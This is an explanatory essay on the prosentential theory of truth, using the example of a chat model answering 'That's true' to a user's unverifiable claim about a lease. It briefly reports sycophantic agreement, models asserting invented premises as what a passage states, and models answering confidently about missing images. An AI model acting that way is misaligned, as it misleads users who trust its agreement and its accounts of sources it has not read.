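# Prosentential theories of truth and language models that affirm claims they cannot verify

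## Truth talk, language models and claims that cannot be checked

Truth talk is the everyday use of the words "true" and "false", as when someone answers "that's true" to a friend, asks whether a rumour is true, or swears that everything in a statement is true. Philosophers have long asked what such talk adds to plain talk about the world. Some defend the prosentential theory of truth, which holds that "that is true" stands in for a whole sentence, much as "she" stands in for a name. They had conversations between people in mind, but language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce the same phrase, often in reply to claims they cannot check.

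Suppose a user types, "The lease I signed in March has no break clause." (A break clause lets a tenant or landlord end a lease early.) The user has not attached the lease or quoted it in an earlier message. The model answers, "That's true."

This reply seems faulty even if the lease turns out to have no break clause. It is much less clear whether the word "true" has anything to do with the fault.

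### The equivalence schema and the rival views of truth

Almost every theory of truth accepts one pattern, which philosophers call the equivalence schema:

*It is true that p if and only if p.*

Any declarative sentence can replace *p* in the schema. In the lease example, it is true that the lease has no break clause if and only if the lease has no break clause. Anyone who accepts either side can infer the other. Nobody can therefore consistently answer yes to "Does the lease lack a break clause?" and no to "Is it true that it lacks one?", but the schema doesn't help anyone find out what is in the lease.

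The logician Alfred Tarski made the pattern famous in the 1930s as a test that any theory of truth must pass, though a theory may go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), revised in June 2026, distinguishes two readings of the pattern, depending on whether the thing that is true is a sentence (a string of words) or a proposition (what a speaker says with those words). The difference matters for the lease, because "The lease I signed in March" refers to a different lease depending on who says it, while a proposition stays the same whoever expresses it.

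Readings also vary in strength. The weakest is that the two sides happen to have the same truth value. A stronger one is that they have the same truth value in every possible situation, and the strongest is that they mean the same thing. Prosentential theorists favor a strong reading, on which a speaker says the same thing with either side.

Theories of truth differ over whether there is more to truth than the schema. Correspondence theorists think there is. They hold that truth is a relation between what someone says and some portion of reality, and that this relation explains why the schema holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prosentential Theory of Truth* gives a common version: *x* is true if and only if there is some segment of reality *y* to which *x* corresponds. On this view, the user's claim would be true because it corresponds to a fact about the document. The lease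 must lack the clause, and the claim must also correspond to that fact.

Epistemic theorists such as C. S. Peirce and Hilary Putnam explain truth in terms of what inquirers could justify. In one well-known version, a true claim is one that would be acceptable in the ideal limit of inquiry, when investigators have all the evidence and have reasoned about it as well as anyone could. The lease example is easy for these theorists because a competent lawyer with the document could settle the matter. Claims whose evidence has vanished are harder, such as a claim about how many people stood in a certain market square one morning in 1300.

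The prosentential theory is a form of deflationism, the family of views on which truth has no underlying nature and "true" is explained by the job the word does. Deflationists often argue from examples. Political history explains why Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and physics explains why the Earth revolves around the Sun, but nothing further seems to explain why both claims are true. In a contrasting example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shared ancestry does explain why two creatures are both mammals. Deflationists must also explain why languages have the word "true", and most answer that it lets people generalise. Someone who trusts Smith completely cannot list every claim Smith will ever make, but can say "Everything Smith says is true."

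None of these views implies that the user's claim is untrue just because the model cannot check it. For correspondence theorists and deflationists alike, whether the claim is true depends on the lease, whether or not anyone reads it. Epistemic theorists do connect truth to checking, but they mean checking by ideal inquirers with all the evidence, and a chat program in a single conversation is far from that. So if the model's reply is at fault, the reason must be something other than the user's claim being false.

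### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the reply is complete. In a chat, the text is the conversation so far, usually preceded by instructions from the developer.

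Developers train the network in stages. They first adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts a very large body of text as well as possible. At this stage, the network tends to continue a document rather than answer anyone. Developers then have people compare or rate candidate replies, and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. Nobody can run such a check on the user's lease. People may well give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. This is one suspected source of sycophantic agreement, in which a model endorses a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when the user states no opinion.

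Some models also have search tools. The model writes a query, the surrounding software runs it and pastes the results into the conversation, and the model continues from the longer text. Opening a file works much the same way.

Facts about the world can therefore reach a reply only through the model's weights or the text of the conversation, and the wording of the lease is in neither. If the lease does have a break clause and the user has misremembered, the user still types the same sentence, so the model is exactly as likely to answer "That's true." Many recent models write out their reasoning at length before they reply, which can reveal a contradiction between two things the user has said but cannot supply the wording of the lease.

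The user's sentence is still some evidence. People who have signed a lease are often a fair source on what it says, and it would not be odd for a friend to take the user's word for it. But verifying a claim here means settling it by evidence other than the word of the person who made it. General knowledge of how common break clauses are would be that kind of evidence, though it would not settle what is in this lease.

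### What a model may be unable to verify

The lease is one example of a large class of private facts about the user, such as what a sister said on the phone, how much is left in a savings account, or whether the back door is locked. Somebody can check these facts, but the model cannot. Claims about documents that the model cannot open are similar. A user may paste a link to a report behind a paywall and add that the report recommends closing the local hospital. The evidence exists in a form the model could use, and the model could verify the claim if it could download the report.

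Events after the end of the training data raise a different difficulty when the model has no search tool, because the evidence it learned from may be out of date. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that by the next day the organisations responsible for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, had announced that the proof passed. A week later, a user might have typed "Someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis" to a model with older training data and no search. The claim would have been true, but the model would have had only the user's word for it, against a century and a half of text describing the problem as open. With search, the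 same model could have confirmed it.

No one can yet verify the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem. The usual example in philosophy is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Such examples can now go out of date quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, alone or with people, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Goldbach's conjecture appears to remain unproved, and *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), a preprint posted on 4 December, still treats it that way. By 2013 a computer search had confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which is a great deal of evidence but not a proof.

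The same preprint shows that a proof can pass its checks without establishing the intended claim. Karazoupis wrote a statement in Lean that looks like Goldbach's conjecture but replaces exact equality with a weaker condition, which the primes 3 and 3 satisfy for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof was valid and passed all six checks that Karazoupis ran. Someone who saw the result and announced "Goldbach's conjecture is true" would have verified only the weaker statement.

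People also affirm claims they cannot verify. Leonhard Euler wrote to Christian Goldbach on 30 June 1742 that he regarded Goldbach's conjecture as an entirely certain theorem, although he could not prove it.

The remaining kind of claim is about experience. If a user writes "My tooth has been aching since breakfast," a dentist might find an abscess, but the user's own word is normally the best evidence anyone has about the ache itself, and in most conversations it would be out of place to ask for more. The claim can also be about the model, as when a user writes "You enjoyed writing that poem" and the model answers "That's true." Models learn to write about enjoyment from text that people wrote about their own lives, so a model could easily give this answer whether or not it enjoyed anything. It is disputed whether models have experiences at all, and it is an open question whether their own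 reports could count as evidence either way.

What a model can verify therefore depends on its tools, its training date and the state of human knowledge. The claim about the Riemann hypothesis, for example, suddenly changed category.

### Content, force and entitlement

Three people might each say "That's true" about the lease. A solicitor says it with the lease open on the desk. A second solicitor, who has never seen the lease, says it to get the client off the phone. An actor says it in a play about a tenant.

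The content of an utterance is what it represents as being the case, and its force is what the speaker does with that content, such as asserting, supposing or asking. Both solicitors' replies have the same content, that the client's lease has no break clause. A speaker could also suppose this ("Suppose the lease has no break clause") or ask about it ("Does the lease really have no break clause?"). Unlike the two solicitors, who assert it, the actor asserts nothing, so the audience would have no grounds to complain of bad legal advice.

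Force can also differ in subtler ways. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill says that there are people on Mars, and Mary answers either "That is true" or "There are people on Mars." On the prosentential theory, both answers have the same content. But the first acknowledges that Bill has spoken and expresses agreement, while Mary could have given the second without having heard him.

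The two solicitors assert the same content with the same force, but only the first is entitled to do so. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment and becomes answerable for it: if the lease does have a break clause, the client can demand an explanation. Entitlement is the speaker's right to make the assertion. The second solicitor lacks it even if both turn out to be correct, since the second was only lucky. Conversely, a solicitor who reads a lease carefully, with no reason to suspect that the landlord has swapped a page, may be entitled to an assertion that is false. Euler's letter is interesting for the same reason, because he told Goldbach explicitly the limits of his grounds, whereas the model's "That's true" includes no such notice.

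The model's reply raises all three questions. What content, if any, does it express about the lease? Is it an assertion, a polite noise, or something closer to the actor's line? If it is an assertion, what could have given the model the right to make it? Much of the disagreement about the prosentential theory and language models is about which of these questions a theory of the word "true" has to answer. If it only has to explain content, the prosentential theory can do so completely and leave the rest to theories of assertion and of knowledge. A critic who thinks that anyone who calls something true already claims some standing to judge it will find this division too convenient.

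One way to test this is to remove the word "true" and have the model answer "Your March lease has no break clause", still without having seen the lease. If this reply has all the same faults as "That's true", to the same degree, then the problem is asserting without grounds, and a theory of "true" need not explain it. If the reply is less faulty, defenders of the prosentential theory have to show that the only difference is that the model is no longer agreeing with the user.

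## How the prosentential theory explains the word "true"

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey thought that speakers could nearly always drop the word "true" without changing what they assert, as the model does when it answers "Your March lease has no break clause." In a 1927 paper, he held that "That snow is white is true" means the same as "Snow is white", and that people add "is true" for emphasis or style. Philosophers call this the redundancy theory.

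"Everything John says is true" is harder, because there is no single sentence to put in its place. Ramsey's solution was to generalise over sentences directly. In modern notation:

*∀p (if John says that p, then p)*

The symbol ∀*p* means "for every *p*", and any whole sentence can replace *p*. One instance is "If John says that snow is white, then snow is white", which no longer contains the word "true".

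The prosentential theory began as a repair to Ramsey's view. In *A Prosentential Theory of Truth*, Grover, Camp and Belnap (1975) agreed with Ramsey that his translations generally preserve what a speaker asserts, but thought they left something out. In the exchange about people on Mars, Ramsey's version of Mary's answer drops the acknowledgement that Bill has spoken, which they call plagiarism. Because "That's true" only makes sense when someone has already made a claim, it also suits people who want to grant a point before arguing with it ("That's true, but ...").

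The other problem is how to read Ramsey's formula aloud. "For everything, if John says that it, then it" is not English, because "it" takes the place of a noun and *p* takes the place of a sentence. Adding "is true" after each "it" fixes the grammar but seems to bring back the word Ramsey wanted to remove. Some critics concluded that the formula had never been grammatical without "true". Grover and colleagues thought the formula was fine and that English simply lacked a ready single word that could stand in for a sentence as "it" stands in for a noun.

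### Prosentences

They call such an expression a prosentence, and they explain it through pronouns. In "Mary wanted to buy a car, but she could only afford a motorbike", "she" takes its content from "Mary". Linguists call this relation anaphora, and "Mary" is the antecedent of "she". This use of "she" is lazy, since the speaker could have repeated "Mary" instead. Repeating the antecedent in "If any car overheats, don't buy it" would change the advice to "If any car overheats, don't buy any car". Here "it" is quantificational, meaning that the speaker uses it to generalise about cars.

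Nouns are not the only expressions with stand-ins. "Did" stands in for a verb phrase in "Mary ran quickly, so Bill did too", and "so" can stand in for an adjective, as in "to make men happy and to keep them so". Grover and colleagues offer four rough criteria for a stand-in for sentences:

- It can go where a declarative sentence can go.
- Speakers can use it anaphorically, in the lazy way or the quantificational way.
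- In each use it has an antecedent, which supplies either one sentence that could replace it or a whole family of such sentences.
- It is generic, so any declarative sentence might turn out to be the one it stands in for.

Franz Brentano had already described "yes" as a prosentence in 1904, and "so" looks like another in "I don't believe Rachel is sick, but if so, she should stay home." But neither word can go everywhere a sentence can, since we don't say, for example, "If she has a fever, then so."

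Grover and colleagues invented the word "thatt" (the final *t* is silent) to show what English would be like with a fully general prosentence. When Mary says that snow is white, John can answer "Thatt," and he is then talking about snow, not about Mary's sentence. His answer would make no sense if nobody had said anything beforehand. Someone who hears that there are people on Mars can begin a reply with "If thatt, ...". Ramsey's formula can now be read as "For every proposition, if John says that thatt, then thatt."

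Their central claim is that English already has two phrases that work like this, "that is true" and "it is true", and that each works as a unit. On this account, the "that" in "that is true" does not refer to Mary's remark, and "is true" does not describe it, any more than the "car" in "carpet" refers to a vehicle.

The claim covers all ordinary talk of truth, not only replies. Grover and colleagues describe a fragment of English, called English\*, where "true" occurs only inside the unbroken phrases "that is true" and "it is true" and inside connectives, phrases that attach to a whole sentence, such as "it-is-not-true-that". They claim that English translates into this fragment "without significant residue". Ordinary English allows speakers to separate "is true" from "that" because doing so is convenient. English speakers usually change a sentence by changing its verb, and a separate verb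 lets them say "That might be true" or ask "Is that true?" It also lets them turn a noun phrase such as "what John said" back into a sentence.

### Four translations

Proudfoot, Ulatowski and Wyatt give a simple lazy case in *Prosentential Theory of Truth in Dorothy Grover (1936–2017)*. Jill complains that the state has charged too much tax, and the tax assessor replies, "That's true." The antecedent of "That's true" is Jill's sentence, and replacing the reply with it gives "The tax the state charged is too high." The assessor has said the same thing about the tax as Jill did, and has not ascribed a property to her statement.

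The quantificational case is "Everything John said is true." In English\* this becomes "For every proposition: if John said that it is true, it is true." Suppose John said that gas prices are too high, that taxes are too high, and that baseball players' salaries are too high. The translation has an instance for each of these claims. It also has endlessly many instances for things John did not say, such as "If John said that gas prices are too low, then gas prices are too low." These extra instances don't make the translation false, because standard logic counts a conditional with a false "if" part as true. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the original sentence does not seem to be about them.

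Belnap had proposed a device in 1973 that gets rid of them. In a conditional assertion, written *A/B*, the speaker asserts *B* on the condition that *A*. If *A* is true, the speaker has asserted *B*. If *A* is false, the speaker has asserted nothing, much as a bet on a horse is off if the horse does not run. Applied to John, this gives:

*∀p (John said that p / p)*

Anyone who asserts this asserts every *p* that meets the condition, so the speaker asserts only that gas prices, taxes and players' salaries are too high. If John had said nothing all afternoon, the speaker would have asserted nothing, whereas on the ordinary conditional the assertion would have been trivially true.

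Grover and colleagues use Belnap's device for "What John said is true", where the speaker is mainly making a position clear, but they keep the ordinary conditional for "Everything John says is true", which they take to be partly about John. The choice matters most in blind endorsement, when a speaker calls something true without being able to say what it was. Someone who never heard John's complaints but trusts him completely might say that everything he says is true. With the ordinary conditional, this speaker has asserted a generalisation about John and understands all of it, whereas with Belnap's device, the speaker has asserted three things about prices, taxes and salaries without knowing what they are.

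Ramsey had trouble with modified uses of "true", such as "might be true". He could turn "It might be true that there are people on Mars" into "There might be people on Mars" by moving "might" to the inner verb, but "Each thing Mark said might be true" has no inner verb to move it to. English\* translates this sentence using the connective "it-might-be-true-that": "For every proposition, if Mark said that it is true, then it-might-be-true-that it is true." Negation works the same way. If Joe says "The sky is cloudy" and Mark answers "That's false", Mark takes over the content of Joe's sentence and negates it, so he has said that the sky is not cloudy.

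The word "true" still appears inside these connectives, where it is not part of a prosentence. Grover and colleagues admit this and suspect that English cannot do without this use of the word. For example, it is hard to deny "If the switch is up then the light is on" unambiguously without putting "It is not true that" in front. They suggest, as a story rather than a theory, that people first used such connectives to add the flavour of a prosentence and later found other uses for them. In *Why Is a Truth-Predicate Like a Pronoun?*, Arvid Båve, though a persistent critic of the theory, argues that the difficulty is easy to avoid by applying the plain operators NOT and MIGHT directly to "that is true". This removes "true" from the operators in the modified prosentences, but it doesn't by itself explain the sentence about the switch.

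The last case involves the word "I". John says "I am greedy", and Mary answers "That's true." Mary has said that John is greedy, which she could also have put as "You are greedy." If she had repeated John's words, she would have called herself greedy. So a prosentence cannot just copy its antecedent's words. The listener has to work out what the first speaker said, with "I" referring to that speaker, and then take the second speaker to be saying the same thing.

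Grover and colleagues do not give a complete rule for this, but they point out that any theory of anaphora needs one. If John says "My son has a wart on his nose" and Bill replies "He is the image of his father", "he" refers to John's son, not Bill's. The lease example depends on the same rule, since the model's "That's true" concerns the lease the user signed, not one the model signed.

### Brandom's revision

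The original theory easily explains "That's true", but most uses of "true" do not contain that phrase. A historian might say "The first sentence Bismarck uttered in 1865 is true." To keep the prosentence as a single unit, Grover and colleagues have to read this as an implicit generalisation, roughly "For any sentence, if it was Bismarck's first of 1865, then it is true." Their translation of "Goldbach's conjecture is true" is more awkward, and they call it messy themselves. Because more than one sentence expresses the conjecture, they need a special connective meaning "is the same conjecture as", along with numbered prosentences to keep track of which is which.

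In *Pragmatism, Phenomenalism, and Truth Talk* (1987), Robert Brandom argued that none of this machinery is necessary. He treats "is true" as an operator that forms prosentences, an idea he developed further in *Making It Explicit* (1994). The operator attaches to any phrase that picks out an utterance, such as a description, a quotation or the word "that", and the result is a prosentence with that utterance as its antecedent. The historian's sentence therefore contains no hidden "any" or "if". Brandom keeps the quantificational treatment for sentences that generalise openly, such as "Everything the policeman said is true."

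Interpretation now has two stages. The listener first uses the phrase to find the antecedent, then works out what content the prosentence takes from it. Suppose a diary shows that Bismarck's first sentence of 1865 was "I slept badly." The diary identifies the antecedent, and since "I" in that sentence refers to Bismarck, the historian has said that Bismarck slept badly. A listener who hasn't seen the diary can't complete even the first stage, despite knowing how to go about it.

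Brandom reached this view by way of the American pragmatists, who thought that people who call something true are mainly endorsing it. P. F. Strawson later defended a similar view, on which "That's true" is a way of agreeing and not a description. Brandom thought this was right about many replies but could not explain sentences such as "If that's true, we should leave," where the speaker does not endorse anything by saying "that's true." Giving "true" a different meaning after "if" would not help. People argue from "It is true that *p*" and "If it is true that *p*, then it is true that *q*" to "It is true that *q*", and the argument would fail if "true" changed its meaning between the premises. A theory of "true" therefore has to explain what "that's true" contributes to content even when nobody is agreeing. Whether an unembedded "That's true" always asserts that content is a further question.

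### How this differs from Quine and Horwich

W. V. Quine held that people need "true" mainly for generalising. They can generalise on "Tom is mortal" and "Dick is mortal" by saying "All men are mortal", without mentioning truth. But to generalise on "Tom is mortal or Tom is not mortal" and "Snow is white or snow is not white", they have to talk about sentences, as in "Every sentence of the form '*p* or not *p*' is true." Quine called this step semantic ascent. When a sentence is quoted, adding "is true" cancels the quotation marks, so someone who says "'Snow is white' is true" is talking about snow.

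Grover and colleagues agree that English speakers need "true" to generalise, but not that this involves talking about sentences. Suppose someone trusts Charley on certain subjects and hears from him that there was a foot of snow in Alabama. They might reason that whenever Charley asserts something in these conditions it is true, that Charley asserted this, and therefore that there was a foot of snow in Alabama. For Quine, the reasoning goes through a claim about a sentence before returning to a claim about snow. On the prosentential reading, "it is true" marks a place for a sentence, and putting "there was a foot of snow in Alabama" there gives the conclusion directly. The prosentential theory also explains "Goldbach's conjecture is true" more easily than Quine's account does, because that sentence contains no quotation marks to cancel.

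Paul Horwich's minimalism is the closer rival. The theory consists of every instance of the equivalence schema, read as being about propositions, with one instance for each proposition, including those no human will ever understand. In Horwich's view, the concept of truth involves nothing more than people's readiness to accept such instances. But Horwich is willing to say that "true" expresses a property, as long as nobody expects that property to have a hidden nature. Horwich also sees no reason to add sentence variables like Ramsey's to English, since the word "true" already serves the same purpose.

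Brandom denies that "is true" is a predicate. If it were one, he thinks, deflationists would have to explain why it does not stand for a property when "has a mass of one gram" does, and the explanation might require a substantial theory of truth. Båve finds this worry unnecessary because deflationists can either accept a harmless property of truth, as Horwich does, or explain, without using the notion of truth, which predicates stand for properties. "Is true" looks like a predicate, and nothing in Brandom's account of operators seems to prevent it from being one.

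### Does the comparison with pronouns explain anything?

Båve objects more generally that the comparison with pronouns adds nothing to the theory. If the prosentential theory were correct, linguists with a complete account of pronouns could work out exactly which sentences "That's true" is equivalent to and what follows from it. They could then delete every mention of pronouns from their results without losing anything. Båve illustrates this with an imagined version of English where "true" occurs only in sentences like "It is true that snow is white." The best theory of that language would just state that "It is true that *p*" is equivalent to *p*, and adding that the phrase resembles a pronoun would be superfluous and misleading.

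Båve also suspects that the term "prosentence" groups together cases that work differently. "It is true that snow is white" is equivalent to the sentence it contains. "Goldbach's conjecture is true" is supposed to be equivalent to a sentence that it picks out but doesn't contain. "Everything the policeman said is true" has many consequences and no single equivalent. Brandom describes all of these as anaphora, but according to Båve, that only applies the same name to three different facts.

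In *The Generality of Anaphoric Deflationism*, Pietro Salis (2019) replies that Båve has the order of explanation backwards, because anaphora can explain why two sentences are equivalent but not the reverse. Salis argues that the typical cases are unified by all being versions of lazy anaphora. Anaphora also explains what speakers do with "That's true", such as acknowledging an earlier claim, which a bare statement of equivalence doesn't explain.

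Båve's rejoinder, *Truth-Predicates Still Not like Pronouns* (2019), gave up part of the original charge. Båve conceded that it was wrong to say prosentential theorists merely redescribe the facts, since "She is happy" really is equivalent to "Mary is happy" because "she" has "Mary" as its antecedent. But Båve maintained that the theorists could still do without the word "antecedent". Roughly, an expression has an antecedent when it takes over another expression's content because of some relation between them in the context and a convention about words of its type. A theorist could say directly that sentences containing "true" take over content in this way.

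This version of the argument seems too strong. A chemist could replace the word "acid" with its definition in every explanation, but that wouldn't make it pointless to call vinegar an acid. The classification is useful if acids share other properties that vinegar also has. Båve accepts this kind of test, having granted in the original paper that the comparison would be worth making if "true" and pronouns turned out to share surprising features.

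The liar paradox may illustrate a feature that prosentences share with pronouns. "This sentence is false" seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. Prosentential theorists answer that a prosentence can't take its content from itself, so the sentence has no content and is neither true nor false. Similarly, a pronoun with only itself as antecedent would refer to nothing. The similarity is perhaps not very surprising, because anything that borrows its content would have this feature.

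For Brandom, "Goldbach's conjecture is true" has to get its antecedent through what "Goldbach's conjecture" refers to, and no ordinary pronoun works this way. Båve's best example of the difference is "The third sentence in the Bible is true." If "she" stands in for "Mary", then "She is happy" and "Mary is happy" are necessarily equivalent, and anyone who understands the connection can see this without further investigation. But understanding "The third sentence in the Bible is true" isn't enough to know what that sentence says, and the Bible might have had a different third sentence. Foreign sentences raise a related difficulty. Someone who knows no German can understand the claim that "Schnee ist weiss" is true, at least well enough to believe it on a German friend's authority. Grover and colleagues suggest that the speaker in effect displays the German sentence and adds "That is true."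 But then a person who doesn't understand the sentence hasn't fully understood the claim either, which seems wrong.

Båve offers a rival explanation of the plain reply "That's true", which none of these examples involves. In this explanation, "that" is a demonstrative, as in "that lamp", and refers to the proposition the first speaker expressed. The equivalence schema then guarantees that "That's true" is equivalent to what the first speaker said. The reply acknowledges an earlier claim because it refers to one. The explanation also deals correctly with "I am greedy", because the proposition John expressed is about John.

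Grover and colleagues anticipated a similar objection based on the reply "That's surprising, but it's true", where "that" and "it" seem to refer to the same thing. They answered that the two words could not refer to the same thing even if both referred, because people are surprised by facts, such as the fact that some dogs have seven legs, and facts are not the sort of thing that can be true or false. This answer is ingenious, but it works less well for "You believe it, but it's not true", since what someone believes and what is true do seem to be the same sort of thing. For this case, they suggest treating "you believe" as another connective, so that the first half means "You-believe-that it is true." The suggestion is coherent, but most people would probably accept it only if they already wanted to avoid referring to propositions.

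The main advantage of the prosentential theory over the demonstrative account of a simple reply is that it avoids propositions. Even this advantage is uncertain, since Grover and colleagues concede that a general theory of anaphora may need some notion of a proposition to explain what an anaphor takes over. Båve is therefore right that "That's true" gives no special evidence for the comparison with pronouns. On both accounts, though, someone who answers "That's true" to the user's claim about the lease has said that the lease has no break clause.

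### Phrases that say more than their antecedents

The remaining objection goes back to Wilson's *Some Reflections on the Prosentential Theory of Truth* (1990). In an Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy example inspired by Wilson's criticisms, Steve says that Boudreaux won the mayoral election, and Kate answers "What that conniving, good-for-nothing bum said was true." On Brandom's view, Kate's description of Steve's remark only picks it out, so she should have said no more than Steve did, but she has obviously also insulted him.

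Grover and colleagues had already supplied the materials for a reply. They observed that when someone says "What John said is true" to make a position clear, it hardly matters that John was the one who said it. This is why they translated the sentence with Belnap's conditional assertion. Treated in the same way, Kate's answer becomes:

*∀p (that conniving bum said that p / p)*

The insult is now in the condition, and Kate asserts only what follows the stroke, that Boudreaux won. Her choice of words for Steve still conveys a low opinion of him, but she doesn't assert it.

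The way people would respond to Kate supports this. A bystander who says "That's not true" is disputing the election result, not defending Steve. If Kate had said "If what that conniving bum said is true, we have a new mayor", she would have insulted Steve just as much without taking a position on who won. The insult behaves like a separate remark, as it would in "That conniving bum has taken my umbrella", which has nothing to do with truth.

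Informative phrases are harder to dismiss. A listener might first hear that their roof has been condemned from the sentence "What the surveyor who condemned your roof told you is true." If no surveyor has condemned it, the listener can fairly complain, and it would be strange to reply that the speaker asserted nothing. Prosentential theorists can say that the speaker took the news about the roof for granted without asserting it. They must then give up the claim that a prosentence never conveys more than its antecedent, though they can still hold that it never *asserts* more. This objection doesn't apply to a plain "That's true", which contains no description of the earlier speaker or claim.

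## What the theory says a model means by "That's true"

On the prosentential theory, when the model answers "That's true" to the user's claim about the lease, the content of its reply is that the user's March lease has no break clause. This content concerns the lease, not the model, the conversation or anybody's evidence. Defenders of the theory can therefore say that the reply is at fault because the model, like the solicitor who has never seen the lease, is not entitled to make that claim.

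### Why the content leaves out evidence

The equivalence schema supports this division. Applied to the lease, its second half refers to a lease and a clause but not to a reader, so the claim can be true even if nobody has read the lease or could read it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the recognition-transcendence of truth. The crowd in the market square in 1300 is a clear case. If a user guesses that exactly 212 people stood there at nine o'clock, and the model answers "That's true", the reply is true provided there were 212 people, although no record of the number survives.

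Epistemic theories of truth conflict with this, and the encyclopedia gives an argument against them. Suppose a claim is true exactly when all the relevant evidence would justify believing it. Evidence can mislead, because every surviving copy of a lease might, for example, omit a break clause that was in the signed original, and both parties might have forgotten it. People with all the evidence could then justifiably believe that the lease has no break clause. The epistemic definition would make that belief true even though the lease has one, which contradicts the schema. Epistemic theorists can reply that such misleading evidence is not ideal, but they then need to explain "ideal" without relying on truth.

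The way people disagree also suggests that evidence is not part of what "That's true" means. If the landlord responded to the model with "That's not true," people would take the landlord to be saying that the lease has a break clause. But if "That's true" meant "I have good evidence that the lease has no break clause," the landlord could correctly say "That's not true" because the model has no evidence, while agreeing that the lease has no break clause. To challenge the model's evidence, the landlord would ask "How would it know?", which leaves open what is in the lease.

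A critic might make the weaker claim that the reply suggests the model has evidence, even if this is not part of the reply's content. Prosentential theorists can accept that. Asserting "Your March lease has no break clause" seems to suggest it too, so the suggestion may come from making any assertion rather than from the word "true".

Deflationists make a similar separation when they explain why people succeed. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith believes that a concert is on Friday, goes that day and hears it. Smith succeeds because the concert is on Friday, and deflationists see no need to add that the belief had a property called truth. Likewise, if the user trusts the model's reply, stays in the flat and so avoids a dispute over unpaid rent, the user succeeds because the lease has no break clause. That explanation doesn't include how the model produced the reply, though this matters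 a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust its next one.

### Conditional, hedged and general replies

A model can also use "that's true" without endorsing the user's claim. "If that's true, you must pay until March" means that if the lease has no break clause, the user must pay rent until March, which leaves open whether the lease has one. The reply still goes beyond what the user has said, because it assumes that the lease runs for a year and that the landlord won't agree to end it early, and the model can't check those things either.

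Models may often treat a user's claim this way without saying "if". In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added premises to school mathematics problems that the problems themselves didn't support. Some premises gave a number the model could use, such as "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", while others were useless, such as "Given that Jones was born in Ohio". With the useless premise, one model answered that it couldn't work out the total in dollars because the problem contained no financial information. With the price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42. Madiraju tested four fairly small models, with 150 problems in each condition. The models called the question unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise was usable.

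As Madiraju accepts, the answer 42 can be read as the conditional claim that if Jones sells each item for $3, the total is $42. The model is fully entitled to that claim. But when the questions were about a written passage, models sometimes began with "The passage states" and then gave the invented premise. That is a false claim about the passage, and it remains false even if the final answer is read as conditional.

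"That might be true" is a more cautious reply, which says that the lease might have no break clause. Here the content plausibly does depend on the speaker's evidence, because "might" often means something like "for all I know". A solicitor who has just read the break clause aloud cannot properly say that the lease might not have one. This dependence comes from "might" and not from "true", since "Your lease might have no break clause" depends on the speaker's evidence in the same way. The model is entitled to the reply because it has no evidence that rules the claim out, though the user doesn't learn much from it.

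A general endorsement commits the model to every claim it covers. Suppose a user pastes in a ten-point summary of a lease and the model answers, "Everything in your summary is true." In effect, the model has said that the rent is £950, that the deposit is five weeks' rent, that the lease has no break clause, and so on for all ten points, so one mistake makes the reply false. If each point has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The model therefore needs much better grounds for this reply than for agreeing with any one point.

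### "You are conscious"

Suppose a user writes "You are conscious" and the model answers "That's true." The rule from the "I am greedy" exchange applies here. "You" refers to whatever the user is addressing, so the model could have expressed the same content with "I am conscious."

Because the claim is now about the model, the reply can look like testimony. When a friend agrees that her tooth aches, her agreement is usually better evidence than the original remark, since she feels the ache. The model's reply has the same grammar, but the grammar explains only how the reply gets its content. The user supplied the claim, and the rule for "you" made it about the model. Neither step added evidence. If the user had written "You are not conscious" and the model had again answered "That's true", the same rule would have produced the opposite claim.

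The rule also doesn't settle what the user meant by "you", which could be the network, this particular conversation or the character the model has learned to portray. If the user's "you" is vague, the reply is vague in the same way. If the claim is clear enough to be true or false, it could be true even though neither the user nor the model can tell.

### Texts the model has not read

In the lease reply, the model has the user's claim word for word and lacks only evidence for it, so the reply isn't a blind endorsement. If the model has seen only the link to the paywalled report on the local hospital and writes "Everything in that report is true", it is endorsing blindly, because it lacks the claims as well as the evidence.

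The claims exist, however, and the unread text fixes the content of the reply. If one of them is that the hospital lost £4 million last year, then the model has said, among other things, that the hospital lost £4 million last year. People who sign contracts without reading them are in a similar position, because they must keep to terms they could not list. (It is a further question whether a network can take over the content of words it never received.)

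Blind endorsement can be reasonable. Someone with good reason to trust a railway timetable can call everything in it true without having read most of it. A model that has seen only a link to a report would need similarly good reason to trust whoever wrote it.

A blind endorsement is worse when the user cannot tell that it is blind. Suppose the user asks, "Is everything in the attached summary true?" but the upload fails, and the model answers, "Yes, that's all true." The summary still exists on the user's computer, so the reply has content, and the user will assume that the model has read it. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports a similar failure with pictures. It removed the images from questions about them in 20 categories, including medicine. Under some conditions, most models still answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time, as though they had seen a picture.

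### Studies that do not exist

Suppose a user mentions a nonexistent study of rented housing, "the 2019 Harcourt study," and the model answers, "What the Harcourt study found is true." The phrase "what the Harcourt study found" should pick out an antecedent, but there isn't one. On Brandom's version of the theory, a prosentence has no content of its own, so the model has said nothing, even though its sentence is grammatical and most people would think they understood it.

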